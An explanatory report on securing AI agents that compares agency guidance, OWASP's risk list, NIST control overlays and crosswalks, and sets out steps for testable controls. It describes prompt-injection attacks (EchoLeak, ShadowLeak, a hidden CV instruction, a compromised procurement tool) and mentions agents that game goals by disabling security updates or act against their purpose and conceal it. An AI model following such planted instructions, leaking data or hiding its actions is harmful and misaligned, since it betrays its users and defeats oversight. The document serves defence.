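# Mapping Agentic AI Security Guidance to Technical Defences and Benchmarks

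## Background: how agents are attacked, and what guidance, controls and benchmarks are

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. When a customer complains, a chatbot writes a reply, but an agent can also look up the order, check the refund rules and pay the money back. An attacker who steers the model can make it pay out money too, and much of agent security aims to prevent that or limit the damage.

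Security agencies, standards bodies and industry groups publish guidance on agent security in the form of advice, lists of risks and catalogues of controls. Researchers, working mostly separately from these groups, build defences and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and attacks with a scoring rule. Organisations that deploy agents need both the guidance and evidence that following it helps. Connecting the guidance to the research requires some knowledge of how agents work and how they fail.

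### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and acts on its output. The software assembles a context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a list of available tools and whatever the agent has fetched so far. The model then generates text from this context. That text may be a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a mailbox search for the word "invoice". The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and passes the updated context back to the model. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer, or until a limit or a person stops it.

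*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides the tools into those that retrieve information (search, read a file) and those that change something (write a file, send an email, run a command). Updating a document takes both kinds, a read and then a write. The tools reach data sources such as mailboxes, web pages and databases, and the agent often has a memory that keeps facts and past actions for later use. The tools run with permissions, which are the accounts, keys and access rights that determine what a call can do. Larger systems add other agents. Some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

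Attacks tend to enter through the context because it combines text from every source. Defenders can intervene a step later, since each tool call passes through ordinary software before it runs. An enforcement point is a place like this, where a control can allow, change or stop an action.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source previously needed its own connector, and MCP replaces these with one common interface. The Model Context Protocol documentation (2026) calls the AI application the host. The host opens one client for each server it connects to, and a server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates. The client requests the server's list of tools, which includes each tool's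 name, plain-language description and input specification. In the documentation's example, the model calls a tool named weather_current with the location San Francisco. The host routes the call to the right server, the server runs it, and the returned text enters the model's context.

MCP covers this exchange but does not specify how an application uses its model or manages the context. An agent can therefore comply fully with the protocol and still trust whatever a tool returns.

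### An email with instructions in it

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that searches, summarises and drafts across Microsoft's office software. They reported it to Microsoft and published it in June under the name EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from that disclosure.

The attacker is an outsider who has no account in the organisation and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee. Copilot can read every email and file that the employee can. The attacker's email contains no malware, only text that looks like ordinary business correspondence, and nothing happens when it arrives. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, it searches for relevant material and adds the attacker's email to the model's context alongside internal documents. While composing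 its answer, the model follows the instructions in the email, picking out confidential details and writing them into a web address. The employee's program loads that address automatically to display the answer. This request sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and knew of no case of its use against a customer. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its type, but "real-world" there describes the product under attack, as there is no known victim.

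Copilot took almost no action itself in this case, since the data leaked when its answer was displayed. A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked against a system closer to a full agent, ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which was connected to a Gmail account and could browse the web. Visually hidden text in an email instructed it to collect sensitive data from the inbox and open a web address containing that data. This time the data left through a tool call made from the provider's servers, so the victim's employer might find no trace of it in its own logs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that each step looks innocent by itself. Receiving mail, retrieving documents and opening a public web page are all things the user wants the agent to do.

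Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or web page. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the person using the agent. In indirect injection, the attacker supplies the third-party content and the user is the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview.

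David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also explains why the problem has lasted by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text in its context, including both the developer's instructions and the stranger's email. Training and marking can make a model less likely to obey the email, but David C doubts that they will ever eliminate the risk. He tells organisations to plan for the residual risk, which is what remains after the controls are in place.

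### The confused deputy and least privilege

Copilot had the employee's access but was following a stranger's instructions. Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

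A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less access misuses to do what they could not do themselves. Hardy blames the permissions rather than the code, which was correct until the operators widened the compiler's rights. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using. His remedy ties each permission to the resource it is for. The compiler would hold permission only for the statistics file, and a user who wanted output written to another file would have to supply permission for that file, which the user who named the billing file did not have.

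That remedy only partly applies to agents, because a compiler that holds two permissions can keep them apart, while a model mixes everything it receives. David C therefore calls the model "inherently confusable". He recommends using conventional software to limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted identity.

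The usual answer is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate says this access should be limited to the exact resources, operations and length of time required, with temporary credentials that expire when the task ends. An agent that summarises mail could then only read mail, so it would have had no browser through which the ShadowLeak email could send data out. EchoLeak is harder to prevent this way, because an assistant that answers questions about internal files has to read them, and the employee was entitled to see them. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, Copilot could summarise the stranger's email or search the company's files, but not both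 in the same run. This would make it considerably less useful, since a question like "what did we promise this supplier?" needs both. Kim and colleagues find the same trade-off between flexibility and security in agent design generally, from the choice of tools and data to the design of memory.

### From a risk to a test result

Discussions of agent security often conflate five things that need to be kept separate. The table uses one example to show all five. Its recommendation paraphrases the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, and the rest is illustrative, with invented figures.

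| Link | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Something harmful that could happen | Text in an incoming email makes the agent send a contract to a stranger |
| Recommendation | One thing that a guidance document tells an organisation to do | Require human approval where an error would cost a lot, for instance when data leaves the network |
| Control | A concrete measure that carries out the recommendation | The software behind the mail tool holds every message to an outside address until the user approves the recipient and attachments |
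| Test | A procedure that could show the control failing | Plant forwarding instructions in 200 emails, let the agent process them, and count messages that leave without approval |
| Test result | What happened, with a stated version and setup | In build 41, none of the 200 attempts got a message out without approval |

Even the complete chain supports only a narrow claim, because the result covers one build and one route by which the contract could leak. It doesn't show what happens when a user approves everything, or whether an agent could leak the contract through a web address.

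The claim is weaker when a recommendation isn't linked to a control, because the recommendation alone doesn't define what to build. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions", but an engineer could implement that in many ways or decide that the model already does it. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds a similar gap in the main standards for AI management, which specify what an organisation should govern and monitor but not where to check an approval threshold, how to block an unsafe tool call, or what evidence someone would need to replay a disputed action.

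A system can appear safe because it has controls, even if nobody has tested them against an attacker. Before EchoLeak was fixed, Copilot had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy against loading content from unapproved sites. The EchoLeak attack bypassed all three, although an auditor who checked only whether controls existed could have passed them. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to entries in the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and in two lists from OWASP, a software security non-profit, which cover risks in language-model applications and in web applications. For example, they match the step in which Copilot retrieves the email to least privilege in the NIST catalogue. The mapping shows which family of controls should have stopped a step, but it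 includes no test, so it cannot show whether a given filter would have done so.

Untested controls seem to be common. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that many tests in agent projects check single components or the expected workflow, but few check whether an action chosen by the model stays inside its boundary. Projects often had controls, but not at the action that needed one. In one case, an interface that required no login could reach the host machine's command shell, and the study found no sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) around it.

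The opposite gap occurs when a benchmark score does not show whether any recommendation has been met. Suppose a vendor reports that its model ignored 95 per cent of the instructions planted in simulated shopping sites, but the buyer's guidance calls for human approval before payments. The score may be sound, but it measures the model's resistance to one set of texts. The buyer still does not know whether a payment can go through without approval.

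### Why the links are hard to make

Guidance and benchmarks come from different people, who write for different readers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address government, critical infrastructure and industry, and sort their advice by whether the reader develops, sells or operates agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) compares several industry and academic frameworks and finds that they also differ in their intended readers: OWASP's agent threat guide suits security engineers and red teams, Google's is for security chiefs and architects, and the paper's own framework is for organisational governance as well as product teams. Benchmark authors mostly want to compare models or defences, and have no particular organisation's duties in mind.

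Recommendations are also hard to match to benchmarks because they describe what an organisation should do, while benchmarks count attempts and tasks. Simulated attacks cannot establish whether a company has "defined legal accountability" for its agents, one of the items in the Australian guidance. A measured rate of successful attacks is also of limited use to an auditor whose guidance document names no acceptable rate. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) warns that oversight without measures suited to agents may become a checklist exercise. The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that the measures themselves are immature. Results can shift with small changes of wording and only partly reflect real deployments, which in its view makes reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible" for now. In the same document, it tells organisations to evaluate their agents continuously, which is still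 reasonable as long as nobody treats a good result as a guarantee.

Shared terms can also mislead. In Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, "confused deputy" mainly means a specific flaw in servers that relay requests to another company's service, which lets an attacker gain access without the user's consent. Someone matching documents by their terms could list the protection against that flaw as a defence against EchoLeak, though it would not have helped there.

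*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compares publication dates and finds that every framework with binding obligations in its sample was final before agents became common or while they were spreading. Standards take years to negotiate, but agents became common in about eighteen months. Technical specifications change much faster than these frameworks. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), whose main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, came eight months after the previous one and removed protocol-level sessions. It also requires web-based requests to name the tool in a header, which gives gateways a convenient new place to refuse a call.

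Older guidance can still apply to agents, and the Australian Signals Directorate argues for handling them within existing security frameworks. General principles go out of date slowly. For example, a least-privilege review would have caught the problem with Hardy's compiler, which could write to a whole directory when it needed to write only one file. Technical details go out of date sooner. A control that tracks an agent by its MCP session identifier will stop working once the system moves to the July version, which no longer has those identifiers.

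## Choosing the guidance and comparing one framework with another

Several organisations publish guidance on securing agents, and much of it overlaps, but each document suits a different job. A risk list helps a team work out what could go wrong. Government advice recommends measures against those risks, and a control catalogue states those measures in terms auditors already use. A certificate helps a customer judge a supplier's product from the outside. Most of these documents are voluntary, and as of October 2026 NIST's controls for agents were still a proposal.

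### Lists of risks

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes the list as a starting point for builders, defenders and decision-makers, and credits more than 100 contributors. The project's leaders announced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which briefly describes each risk and gives an incident for six of the ten.

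| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions turn the agent to an attacker's purpose | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q, an AI assistant |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent picks up while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
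| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Plain-language input ends in an attacker's code running | AutoGPT, an open-source agent |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted memories change the agent's behaviour long afterwards | Google's Gemini |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated pipelines and does more damage as it goes | None |
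| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts on its own, against its purpose, and may conceal it | Replit, a coding platform |

The claim by Sotiropoulos and colleagues that these "are not theoretical risks" is easier to accept for some entries than for others. The announcement gives no incident for four of them, and EchoLeak has no known victim. The list is good evidence of what a large group of practitioners worries about. But the announcement gives no frequencies, so ASI01's place at the top doesn't mean that goal hijacking is the most likely attack on any particular agent.

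The entries also overlap. In the ShadowLeak attack, hidden text redirected the agent (ASI01), which then used its browsing tool to send data out (ASI02). Either a filter for hidden text (ASI01) or a limit on web addresses (ASI02) might have stopped the attack alone. A team can therefore list a defence for each of the ten entries and still leave the browsing tool open to misuse.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue for ordinary computer networks. Most of OWASP's entries describe a type of failure, whereas an ATLAS technique describes a step that an attacker takes, so ATLAS is more useful to people who plan attack exercises or write detection rules.

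The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both OWASP's material and ATLAS for threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. But it thinks ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications focus on the weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks that only agents face. It doesn't extend that criticism to OWASP's agent list, which it includes in its further reading. Anyone who starts from ATLAS should check whether the current version covers the features that distinguish their agent from a chatbot, such as delegation to other agents.

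### Advice from six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The guidance is not legally binding. It lists risks and recommends more than 100 practices.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. Design and configuration risks come from decisions such as checking a permission once at start-up and relying on that answer for every later call. Behaviour risks include an agent reaching its goal in an unwanted way. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a reboot. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, through which one error can spread. Accountability risks arise when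 it is hard to find out afterwards which agent or design choice caused an action.

These categories overlap as much as OWASP's do. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company connects a third-party scheduling component to its customer support agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses the agent's stored permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies put this scenario under design and configuration. A reader using OWASP's categories would probably look for it under identity and privilege abuse or the supply chain.

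The practices are grouped into four stages: design, development, deployment and operation. Design is mostly for developers, while deployment and operation are mostly for vendors and operators. An organisation that buys its agents can start with the later stages and ask its supplier about the earlier ones, such as whether each agent has its own cryptographic keys. There are more than 100 practices in total, but some repeat. For example, least privilege appears under design, under operation and in an appendix of prerequisites.

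Before describing any practices, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. This is their most consequential recommendation. An insurer that lets an agent settle claims has probably departed from the guidance, however many of the practices it follows. It may have good reasons, but an honest compliance report would put the departure first. The agencies seem to expect some departures, since they also recommend that high-stakes actions have both a person's approval and agreement among several agents.

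### NIST's controls and the missing agent volume

NIST's SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. It groups the controls into 20 families, such as access control, and gives each one an identifier, such as AC-6 for least privilege. NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. A control overlay is a selection adapted to one kind of system. According to NIST, an overlay can include controls from the catalogue, modify them, fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, and add guidance for implementers.

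NIST began work on overlays for AI in 2025 under the name COSAiS. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, it changed the name to COSIS on 20 October 2026 because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents from before the order keep their old wording, so searching for only one name will miss part of the project.

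NIST has not published the agent overlay. In January, NIST (2026) planned it as NISTIR 8605D, the last of five volumes, covering both single agents and groups of agents. In October, the project page still listed both as proposed use cases. The newest working document there was the January outline, which deals with predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify, such as one that screens job applicants.

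The timetable has slipped as well. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. It later aimed to release drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, but neither was on the project page in October. NIST intends to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it has the resources. Companies already deploying agents need other guidance in the meantime.

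The January outline at least gives the form of an entry, which records the control's identifier, whether the moderate baseline already includes it, the stage of the system's life it applies to, any changes, and the relevant attack from NIST's own taxonomy. NIST adds explanatory text to all eleven sample controls in the summary table and adjusts an open value in one, but it does not change the requirement itself in any of them.

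That explanatory text is specific enough to mislead someone who applies it to a different kind of system. For predictive AI, NIST explains AC-6 as making the model available only to authorised people, and asks for minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines. With an agent, limiting what the model can reach through its tools is more pressing. The predictive wording touches on this by including models' access rights, but a team that copied it into an agent policy could spend most of its effort on controlling who may log in.

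NIST's method is easier to reuse for agents than the text of its controls. NIST maps known attacks to controls, marks the controls that organisations should already have, and then adapts the selection to the use case. For ShadowLeak, an obvious candidate is SC-7(10), which covers preventing data from leaving a system. A version for agents would need to add that opening a web address can itself send data out.

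NIST expects an organisation using the overlays to have a working security programme and the whole moderate baseline in place, though it has asked reviewers whether that is the right assumption. A start-up without the baseline would have to build it first. Organisations can also adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so a supplier's statement that it "uses the NIST overlays" means little without a list of the controls it selected.

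### Certificates and laws

AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for certifying AI agents. The company is a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. Certification suits procurement because a customer usually cannot inspect a supplier's code or logs. A certificate covers only what the standard requires, so the customer needs to know what the standard leaves out. OWASP's crosswalk, discussed below, is useful for finding this out.

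Whether a law applies to an agent depends mainly on what the agent does. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally count as high-risk, while one that books meeting rooms would not. The article names attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but it doesn't mention agents or prompt injection. The Act is binding, though the date Article 15 begins to apply depends on the kind of system. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is written for agents but is voluntary.

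Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile is a voluntary document that adds AI priorities to the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a legal commentary from the comment period in January 2026, suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs may come to use the profile as a benchmark for diligence. Although this is a prediction about a draft, it gives organisations a reason to record why they set a recommendation aside, in case someone later asks.

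### How to read a crosswalk

Few organisations can follow only one of these documents, so someone usually makes a crosswalk, a table that links the entries of one framework to those of another. The simplest kind has two columns and no explanation. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, give the example of a standard whose identity governance control maps to AC-2, account management, in the NIST catalogue. A reader has to open both documents to find out whether the two controls are equivalent, one helps to achieve the other, one has to come first, or they merely overlap.

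Their report, NIST IR 8477, proposes labels for such links. One group comes from set theory and treats each entry as a collection of content. The examples here compare the agencies' guidance with the OWASP list or with itself. They are illustrative and are judgements about meaning.

| Relationship | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The two entries have the same content, perhaps in different words | The agencies' advice to developers to avoid persuasive tool descriptions, and their later advice to operators to do so |
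| Subset of | The other entry contains everything in this one, and more | OWASP's insecure inter-agent communication, compared with the agencies' structural risks |
| Superset of | This entry contains everything in the other, and more | The agencies' structural risks, compared with OWASP's cascading failures |
| Intersects with | The entries overlap, but each has content that the other lacks | "Rogue agents" in OWASP's list and in the agencies' guidance |
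| No relationship | The entries share no content | OWASP's unexpected code execution and the agencies' accountability risks |

The two frameworks use "rogue agents" to mean different things, so a hurried mapper could wrongly mark the entries as equal. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the term for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance uses it mainly for an agent that an attacker has compromised, perhaps through stolen credentials, and that then spreads false information to other agents. That guidance discusses misaligned goals and deception separately, as behaviour risks. Better credential protection would help against compromised agents but do almost nothing about an agent that departs from its instructions unprompted.

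To catch such cases, Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to state whether they compared the wording of the entries (syntactic), their meaning (semantic) or the results of carrying them out (functional). For example, two NIST frameworks contain almost the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal when compared by meaning, provided that both words refer to the same people.

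Set labels describe similarity, but someone who has to comply with two documents usually wants to know whether work on one counts towards the other. IR 8477 has a separate "supports" label for this, with three optional refinements. Suppose a framework requires human control over payments. A confirmation screen is an *example of* how to achieve that, since the organisation could choose another method. If the framework also requires a named person's approval, naming that person is *integral to* the requirement, because the organisation can't meet it otherwise. Listing every tool that can move money *precedes* human control over payments, because the organisation has to know about the tools before it can control them.

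Even a carefully chosen relationship label is an opinion. NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* defines a relationship as a comparison that a document's developer "asserts". The expert who makes a mapping may also own one of the frameworks in it and may want that framework to look compatible with a better-known one. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording a reason for every link and having other experts review a sample early on. They also advise mappers to include only the strongest direct links, because a table that includes every faint connection stops being useful. A crosswalk with no stated purpose or reasons can still serve as an index to passages worth reading, but it is poor evidence of compliance.

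### Why links do not add up

Crosswalks become riskier when people chain them. For example, a supplier may meet framework A while its customer requires framework C. Nobody has compared A with C, but there are published crosswalks from A to B and from B to C.

| Framework | Requirements |
|---|---|
| A | Log every tool call. Alert staff when the system refuses a call. |
| B | Alert staff when the system refuses a call. Have a person approve every payment. |
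| C | Have a person approve every payment. Train the approvers to recognise fraud. |

A and B both require the alert, and B and C both require the payment approval, but A and C share no requirements. A spreadsheet that joined two-column crosswalks would still list A as related to C, and the supplier could claim a match with the customer's framework without meeting any of its requirements.

The relationship between A and C can sometimes be inferred from how each relates to B. If B contains all of A, and C contains all of B, then C contains all of A. Likewise, if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. If A contains all of B, and B overlaps C, then A overlaps C. But if A is only part of B, the overlap between B and C may lie in the rest of B, so the relationship between A and C remains unknown. These inferences require the same basis for every comparison. If A and B have identical wording,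 and B and C have identical meaning, it does not follow that A and C are equal in either wording or meaning.

Scarfone and colleagues give a similar warning about "supports" links. One entry may support a second in a different way than the second supports a third, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions. They also provide rules for automatically converting set labels into supporting ones, but not for "intersects with", because that label records an overlap without describing it. Someone has to examine those pairs by hand. It also makes sense to check any chain that passes through an intersection by comparing the documents at its two ends directly.

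### OWASP's crosswalk to AIUC-1

On 25 May 2026 OWASP published a crosswalk between AIUC-1 and its agentic Top 10. The accompanying summary, OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), describes a mapping in both directions, so certificate holders can look up the risks that AIUC-1's requirements address, and readers of the risk list can find matching requirements. The crosswalk also identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, and the summary names five of them. The agencies' guidance includes material relevant to each of these five. The summary doesn't define its labels, so the middle column here is an interpretation.

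| Gap area in AIUC-1 | Probable meaning | Related practices from the six agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Knowing which agent acted, and with what authority | Give each agent its own keys or certificates, and refuse any agent missing from a trusted registry |
| Runtime containment | Limiting what a running agent can reach or damage | Put high-risk agents in separate domains, with no ability to write to the logs |
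| Architectural monitoring | Watching how the parts of a system interact | Monitor internal processes as well as inputs and outputs, and log exchanges between agents |
| Supply chain attestation | Proof that a component is genuine and unaltered | Allow only approved tools and versions, and make agents prove that they are running the expected code |
| Schema controls | Fixed formats for tool inputs and messages | Describe tools in a consistent format, and check the integrity and freshness of messages |

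A customer can turn the right-hand column into questions for a certified supplier. The supplier may already do everything listed there, because a gap in the crosswalk means only that the certificate might not require a protection, not that a given product lacks it.

OWASP compared AIUC-1 with its own Top 10, so the comparison would not reveal gaps in subjects that the Top 10 leaves out. Accountability may be one such subject. It is one of the agencies' five categories, but no OWASP entry is mainly about tracing who was responsible for an action. A customer who cares about accountability should compare AIUC-1 directly with the agencies' guidance.

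A crosswalk also compares particular editions. A later version of AIUC-1 can fill a gap, or reword a requirement so that an existing link is no longer accurate. Before relying on the May mapping, a customer should check which edition the supplier's certificate refers to and whether that edition adds anything in the eight areas.

### Existing frameworks or new ones

These choices reflect a disagreement about whether agents need their own security framework. The six agencies think they do not. Agents run on ordinary software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same attacks as other systems, so the Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to manage them within established cyber security frameworks. Organisations can then apply familiar principles, such as defence in depth and continuous monitoring, and govern agents consistently with their other systems. NIST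 similarly describes its risk management framework as technology-neutral, meaning that it works for any type of information system without modification.

OWASP's contributors put more weight on what is new. In the press release for the Top 10 (OWASP, 2025), Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's earlier list for language models, says that the spread of agents brings "a different class of threats" into view. Rock Lambros, chief executive of the security firm RockCyber, argues in the same release that earlier work dealt with single interactions with a model, whereas agents can plan, persist and delegate across many systems. Both argue for additional guidance on problems that the older documents didn't anticipate, but neither asks organisations to abandon their existing frameworks. Wilson says that OWASP will keep updating the language-model list alongside the new one.

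The agencies concede part of that case. They accept that rules designed for human staff do not always carry over to agents, that the relevant standards are immature, and that examining components one at a time is not enough when the danger lies in how they interact. For the last problem they recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in how a whole system is controlled. It came from safety engineering and predates agents, so even here the agencies are extending an older discipline.

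Incident response gives firmer evidence that existing frameworks need new content. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that, after a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST concluded that conventional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST is responding by updating its existing guide and adding documents on agents. The incident practices it published with two other agencies in October 2026 also build on existing NIST frameworks, but they define a new type of incident in which the AI system is the source of the trouble and not its target, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. NIST's project on agent identity also starts from established standards, which NIST says do not yet meet all of the project's aims, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI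 agent identity and authorization*.

Much of the disagreement is about whether existing controls need only a new explanation or the requirements themselves have to change. NIST's eleven sample controls support the agencies' view, since none needed a new requirement. But those samples are for predictive AI, which doesn't choose tools or act through them, so the agent volume would be a much better test. NIST has also asked reviewers to suggest controls that its catalogue lacks.

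The evidence so far supports the agencies' view that agent security belongs in an organisation's existing security programme, and the view of OWASP's contributors that it needs new material. A separate programme for agents would duplicate work and leave gaps between teams, because the security department already looks after the accounts, networks and logs involved. But new material is needed because an existing control can pass its usual check while the agent remains exposed. Before the EchoLeak fix, for example, Copilot would probably have passed an ordinary access review despite being vulnerable.

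## Turning a recommendation into a control that can be tested

To avoid passing a review and staying exposed, a team has to restate each recommendation precisely enough that a test could show the control failing. This takes seven steps:

1. Fix the system's boundary and the attacker's access.
2. Restate the recommendation as a claim that could be false.
3. Find the enforcement point.
4. Choose the mechanism.
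5. Choose the evidence.
6. Set a pass mark before testing.
7. Record the residual risk and the changes that would require a retest.

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) propose a similar procedure in *AI-GRACE*. It starts from an objective, obligation or risk and works towards the technical capabilities an organisation needs, with acceptance criteria for each. They illustrate it with a fictional bank and say its benefits still need empirical evaluation. The seven steps focus more on the attacker, but they too are based on reasoning, not trials.

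### The system and the attacker

The over-privileged procurement agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is a good worked example. In the full scenario, other agents also come to trust its output. The guidance doesn't name the low-risk tool that lets the attacker in, so this example uses a delivery tracker run by an outside company. The tracker and all the figures for this agent below are illustrative.

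The boundary should include everything that affects whether a payment goes out: the model and its version, its standing instructions, the tools, the software that runs tool calls, the approval screen, the accounts, and the interfaces to the finance and contract systems. If the team leaves out the other agents that rely on this one, it should record the exclusion so that no one later reads the test results as covering them.

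The attacker's access also needs to be specified carefully, because the scenario allows two attacks. The attacker could plant instructions in the tracker's replies that lead the agent to request a payment. Or, if the tracker runs under the agent's account, the attacker could bypass the model and call the finance system directly. The agencies write that attackers "inherit the agent's excessive privileges", which fits either attack. Making the model less likely to follow instructions in tool output helps only against the first.

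The tests should therefore assume an attacker who controls everything the tracker returns, can use any credential the tracker can reach, knows how the defences work and can keep trying. This attacker can't log in as an employee or change the finance system's settings.

### A claim that could be false

The agencies advise organisations to prevent agents from "autonomously executing high impact actions or outputs without prior human approval". Before anyone can test this, someone has to decide which actions are high-impact, who may approve them and what an approval covers. The company might settle on this claim:

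*No payment above $5,000, change to a supplier's bank details or contract amendment takes effect unless a named buyer has approved that exact recipient, amount and text.*

The claim that an agent cannot make a $6,000 payment without approval is testable, because a single unapproved payment of that amount would disprove it. A vaguer claim, such as "our agent supports human oversight", is almost impossible to disprove, since any approval button would satisfy it.

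*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a compact format for attack tests called a threat snapshot. It records where the attack enters, the attacker's objective, where testers look for the attack's effects and how they score it. In one snapshot, planted text tells a research agent to add web links containing the user's email address and ID number to its report. The attack scores 1 if the agent adds the links and fills in both values, and 0.5 if it adds the links but leaves the placeholders. Partial scores help show how far an attack got. For the procurement agent, the important distinction is between a payment the agent requested and one the finance system made.

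### Where the control acts

A payment goes through several stages. The model writes a tool call, the agent's software forwards it, and the finance system accepts it and instructs the bank. The company could put its approval rule at any of these stages:

- In the model's instructions, the rule works only when the model obeys it.
- In the agent's software, it works whatever the model writes, but it misses a compromised tracker that calls the finance system directly.
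- In the finance system, it covers both attacks.

A control is usually strongest at the last point that every route to the harm must pass through. But some checks have to happen earlier because later systems lack the information they require. For example, the finance system may record that a buyer approved an invoice, but not whether anyone ordered the goods.

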